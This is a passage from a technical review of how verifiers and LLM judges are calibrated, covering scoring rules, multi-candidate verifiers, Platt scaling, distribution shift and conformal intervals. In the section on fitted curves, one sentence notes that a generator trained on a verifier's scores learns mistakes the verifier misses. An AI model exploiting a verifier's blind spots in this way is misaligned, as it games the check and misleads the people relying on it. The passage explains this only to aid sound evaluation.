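| Gives each prompt's success rate | 0 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 50% (all ties) |
| Perfect order, arbitrary offsets | 0.45 | 0.275 | 0.75 | 100% |

The verifier that can't distinguish between two answers to the same prompt scores better on all three standard measures, including AUROC, which is supposed to measure discrimination. This verifier discriminates only between prompts. For a calibrated verifier, resolution is the variance of its probabilities, which is the sum of a between-prompt part and a within-prompt part. Only the within-prompt part helps with best-of-N selection, and for this verifier it is zero.

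The two kinds of information fit together neatly on the scale of log-odds, $\ell = \log\big(p/(1-p)\big)$. Suppose exactly one of two answers to a prompt is right, and the two answers' chances $p_1$ and $p_2$ are independent. The chance that the first is the right one is

$$\frac{p_1(1-p_2)}{p_1(1-p_2) + p_2(1-p_1)} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\ell_1-\ell_2)}}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model with log-odds as the utilities. If exactly one of two answers is right, it is the first one 80 per cent of the time when their probabilities of correctness are 0.8 and 0.5, and also when they are 0.5 and 0.2. Comparisons between right and wrong answers therefore determine the log-odds for each prompt only up to an added constant. Labels that mark single answers as right or wrong determine that constant.

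So a verifier that both ranks answers and gives calibrated probabilities needs evidence about what distinguishes one answer to a prompt from another, evidence about how often answers to that prompt are correct, and training labels from many prompts of varying difficulty. Tests should measure how well it ranks answers to the same prompt separately from how well it is calibrated across prompts.

### Training on right and wrong labels

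The explanatory verifier that Garg and colleagues trained from Qwen3-8B rates two solutions together, but the reward for each rating depends on an absolute label of whether that solution was correct. Training converts a rating $v$ to $\hat{p} = 0.1 + 0.08v$ and gives a reward of $\log \hat{p}$ if the solution is right and $\log(1-\hat{p})$ if it is wrong.

If a solution has a chance $p$ of being right, the expected reward is highest when $\hat{p} = p$. Rewards with this property are called proper scoring rules, and they encourage intermediate ratings, whereas the reward in *V1* favoured extreme ones. A verifier should rate a solution 6.25 if it thinks the chance is 60 per cent and 8.75 if it thinks the chance is 80 per cent, so dividing the rating by ten doesn't give the probability. Everything above 90 per cent should get a 10, so even an ideal verifier would tie its best candidates.

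Garg and colleagues first trained a model on 3,634 pairs of solutions to 628 maths questions. During training, the model stopped scoring nearly everything high and steadily improved at identifying the better solution and, more usefully, at detecting when both were wrong. On problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the gap between its ratings of right and wrong solutions widened and the ratings varied less.

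A wide gap between the ratings of right and wrong solutions is mainly evidence of discrimination, though Garg and colleagues present it as better calibration. If right solutions were rated 9 and wrong ones 5, the gap would be wide, but the ratings would be poorly calibrated, because half of the solutions rated 5 should be right.

A later stage of training added coding problems, and the ratings drifted towards 5. A verifier that can't tell right answers from wrong ones, and has seen about as many of each, maximises this reward by rating everything 5, which makes its ratings calibrated but useless for comparing answers. Garg and colleagues suspected that the problems were too hard for the verifier's token budget, so they doubled the length limit and removed the hardest problems, among other changes.

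The trained verifier can judge every solution wrong, whereas a tournament always picks a winner. A system can therefore generate two solutions and generate more only if the verifier rejects both. With Qwen3-32B writing the solutions to AIME 2025, this rule reached 77 per cent accuracy and used 75 per cent of the tokens that majority voting needed.

### Reading every candidate at once

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) extend this from two candidates to 64 in *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*. Their verifier is a small network that takes as input the activations a language model produces while writing its final answers and the share of solutions that reached each answer. It outputs a probability of correctness for every candidate. As a control, they trained the same network on one solution at a time.

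The table compares the two when each picks one of 64 solutions generated by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. The ECE measures the calibration of the probability attached to the chosen answer.

| | MATH | AIME | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without selection | 67.6% | 27.5% | 24.3% |
| Accuracy, scoring each alone | 72.5% | 46.2% | 31.8% |
| Accuracy, reading all 64 | 76.1% | 51.0% | 35.4% |
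| ECE, scoring each alone | 0.213 | 0.316 | 0.450 |
| ECE, reading all 64 | 0.132 | 0.075 | 0.130 |

Weighted voting achieves some of this gain with less computation. It adds up the isolated probabilities of all the solutions that reached the same answer, so it also uses the whole set. On MATH, voting with one isolated verifier, a simple probe, got 75.0 per cent right, and its ECE of 0.126 was slightly better than the joint verifier's. Over five benchmarks, the joint verifier beat the best isolated method, with or without voting, by 1 to 5 percentage points when it read all 64 solutions, but it had no advantage with only four. Its improvement in calibration on the harder sets is more impressive, since voting with the probe had an ECE of 0.122 on AIME and 0.289 on Omni-MATH.

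Choosing the answer with the highest score also worsens calibration. The probe's ECE was 0.121 on individual Omni-MATH answers, but it rose to 0.230 on answers chosen from 4 candidates, 0.330 from 16, and 0.419 from 64. One cause is random error, because the highest of 64 noisy scores is usually too high.

A second cause would remain even if every isolated score were perfectly calibrated. Suppose half of all problems are easy and half are hard, with 90 per cent of answers correct on the easy ones and 10 per cent on the hard ones. Every correct answer looks convincing, and so does one wrong answer in five. Among all convincing answers, 83 per cent are correct, so an isolated verifier that can't recognise a hard problem gives each of them a score of 0.83. Most convincing answers come from easy problems, but best-of-64 selection takes one answer from every problem, so half of its choices come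 from hard problems. A convincing answer is correct 98 per cent of the time on an easy problem and only 36 per cent on a hard one. The chosen answers are therefore correct 67 per cent of the time, though each has a score of 0.83.

A verifier that reads all 64 answers can detect that 92 per cent look convincing on an easy problem but only 28 per cent on a hard one. It can then give a convincing answer a probability of 0.98 on the easy problem and 0.36 on the hard one. If its probabilities are correct given the whole set, the chosen answer's probability stays correct, because choosing the highest uses no information beyond that set.

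This is the best case for saying that isolated scores lose calibration because they lack a comparative reference. The scores do lose calibration in the forecaster's sense, but Bradley-Terry doesn't explain why.

### Correcting the scores afterwards

Developers can also repair the probabilities without retraining the verifier. Platt scaling converts a raw score $s$ to

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(as+b)}}$$

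and chooses $a$ and $b$ to fit a set of answers already marked right or wrong. Isotonic regression fits any non-decreasing curve instead, which is more flexible but needs more data. With a positive $a$, Platt scaling never changes the order of the answers, so it can't help with best-of-N selection.

In *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026) recalibrated the trust score of a verifier that checks a model's claims about molecules and materials against databases. The verifier is therefore not reference-free. Its trust score is the share of checked claims that pass. On 484 held-out items, Platt scaling reduced the score's ECE from 0.111 to 0.060, and isotonic regression reduced it to 0.088. The models' own stated confidence had an ECE of 0.139 on a largely overlapping set of items.

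An ECE of 0.060 is less impressive than it looks, because giving every item a score of 0.81, the share of items that were correct, would produce an ECE of zero. The Brier score, where lower is better, is more informative. It would be 0.154 for that constant forecast, and it was 0.121 for the raw trust score and 0.111 for the scaled one. The trust score therefore does separate right claims from wrong ones. The improvement of 0.010 from scaling must be entirely calibration, since Platt scaling leaves the groups of equally scored items unchanged.

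### When the fitted curve stops working

A calibration curve describes the answers used to fit it. Polat and colleagues found that 22 per cent of the molecular formulas in their study were wrong, but the rate was 1 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 46 per cent for Qwen3-235B. If a check flagged 90 per cent of wrong formulas and 10 per cent of right ones, whichever model wrote them, 28 per cent of the flagged formulas across the whole study would be right. That share would be 92 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 12 per cent for Qwen3-235B.

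By Bayes' rule,

$$\log\frac{P(\text{right} \mid s)}{P(\text{wrong} \mid s)} = \log\frac{P(s \mid \text{right})}{P(s \mid \text{wrong})} + \log\frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})}$$

If a new generator changes only how often answers are right, only the last term changes. That term is the same for every score, so the old calibration is wrong by a constant on the log-odds scale. This constant is another form of the missing offset, and refitting $b$ on a modest number of marked answers from the new generator would correct it.

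Difficulty works the same way when harder problems only produce more wrong answers. In the study by Polat and colleagues, formula errors rose from 0 per cent for well-known compounds to 58 per cent for recent ones. But harder problems may also produce more convincing wrong answers, which changes the first term on the right too. Training a generator on the verifier's own scores can also change that term, because it rewards mistakes the verifier misses. Adjusting $b$ can't correct for such a change, and if wrong answers start to outscore right ones, no increasing curve can correct for it either.

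In a different domain, an answer that fails a check can even be more likely right than wrong. Polat and colleagues' database contained band gaps (a property of materials) calculated with a method that underestimates them by 1 to 2 electronvolts, whereas the language models usually gave experimental values. A simple check against the database flagged 116 band gaps as errors, but 107 were correct. A curve fitted to molecular formulas would have given those correct values low probabilities. Polat and colleagues fixed the problem by accepting either kind of value.

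### Intervals for answers with no right or wrong

There is no test of whether a summary or a picture caption is correct, so researchers calibrate judges against human ratings. One method puts an interval around each score that should contain the human rating 90 per cent of the time. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Sheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does this with conformal prediction, which assumes nothing about how the errors are distributed.

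In its simplest form, the method starts with 99 answers that humans have rated. We compute how far the judge's prediction is from each rating and sort these errors. If the 90th smallest error is 1.5, the interval for a new answer is the judge's prediction plus or minus 1.5. When the new answer comes from the same source as the other 99, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so there is a 90 per cent chance that it is no larger than the 90th smallest of the original errors.

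The old and new answers must be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their joint distribution. A new generator, harder questions or stricter raters would each break this condition. The prediction rule must also come from separate data, since a rule makes smaller errors on the answers used to fit it.

More elaborate methods let the width vary from answer to answer. With one of these, R2CCP, Sheng and colleagues got intervals averaging 0.69 points wide for GPT-4o mini's ratings of whether summaries were consistent with the article, and 2.62 points wide for its ratings of the same summaries' coherence, both on a scale from 1 to 5. On four reasoning data sets with only about 200 answers each, the method's intervals contained the human rating 84 to 86 per cent of the time instead of the intended 90. Sheng and colleagues split the data at random, so a shift can't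 explain the shortfall, which is probably due to fitting the method to only about 100 answers.

*VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) applied R2CCP to three judges that read both images and text. The table groups 14 sets of tasks by the average width of the 90 per cent intervals for one judge, LLaVA-Critic-7B, again on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Average width | Sets of tasks |
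|---|---|
| Below 2.5 | AesBench (2.08), MM-Vet (2.18), WIT, COCO |
| 2.5 to 3.2 | Mind2Web, Conceptual Captions, TextVQA, LLaVA-Bench, VisitBench, ChartQA |
| Above 3.2 | ScienceQA, MathVista, DiffusionDB, InfographicsVQA (3.50) |

AesBench is about aesthetics and InfographicsVQA is about reading infographics. A scale from 1 to 5 spans four points, so the interval widths of 2.08 for the easiest tasks and 3.50 for the hardest cover 52 and 88 per cent of it. Kumar and colleagues put these shares at about 40 and 70 per cent.

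Over the whole collection, the three judges' average interval widths ranged from 2.85 to 3.13 points. Intervals this wide contain little information. Human ratings in this collection lean towards the top of the scale. If only a tenth of the answers were rated 1, an interval from 2 to 5, which is 3 points wide, would contain 90 per cent of the ratings without any judge.

Despite the paper's title, the judges don't rank especially well either. Their scores correlated with the human ratings at 0.30 to 0.46, and because these figures pool answers to different questions, they don't measure how well a judge would choose among several answers to one question. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest correlation and the narrowest intervals, although it was by far the most overconfident. It put more than 99 per cent of its probability on one grade for 83 per cent of the answers, but matched the human rating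 exactly only 32 per cent of the time. The small probabilities it gave to the other grades still helped predict the human rating.

Some of the intervals' width comes from the human ratings. Each answer in the collection had only one annotator's rating, so even an ideal judge would need an interval wide enough to cover that person's inconsistency. The same judge and method gave intervals 4.5 times narrower for captions rated by several people. The captions were also a single, well-defined task, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference came from cleaner ratings. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* found that different judges' interval widths for the same text summaries correlated at 0.32 to 0.38, which suggests that some summaries are harder to rate whoever judges them.

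A 90 per cent guarantee over all tasks can also conceal the problem described at the start of this section, because the intervals might contain the rating 99 per cent of the time on easy tasks but only 81 per cent on hard ones. Kumar and colleagues therefore calibrated each group of tasks separately. This narrowed the intervals for easy tasks and improved coverage for hard ones, but a developer has to know which group a new task belongs to.

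A probability for an open-ended answer needs to refer to an event that someone could check. Girrbach and colleagues used the probability of "yes" as a score. It lies between 0 and 1, but without a definition of a "good" answer, nobody could count how often answers are good and show that a score of 0.8 should have been 0.6. A judge can be calibrated to an event with a measurable frequency, such as "at least two of three annotators from this pool would rate the answer 4 or higher". The resulting probabilities are comparable across prompts where that calibration holds, but they still describe only those annotators' ratings. On 2,001 answers from one benchmark that Girrbach and colleagues used, people's ratings averaged 3.81 out of 5 and GPT-4's averaged 3.62, so a judge whose average matched one set of ratings would miss the other by about 0.2 points.
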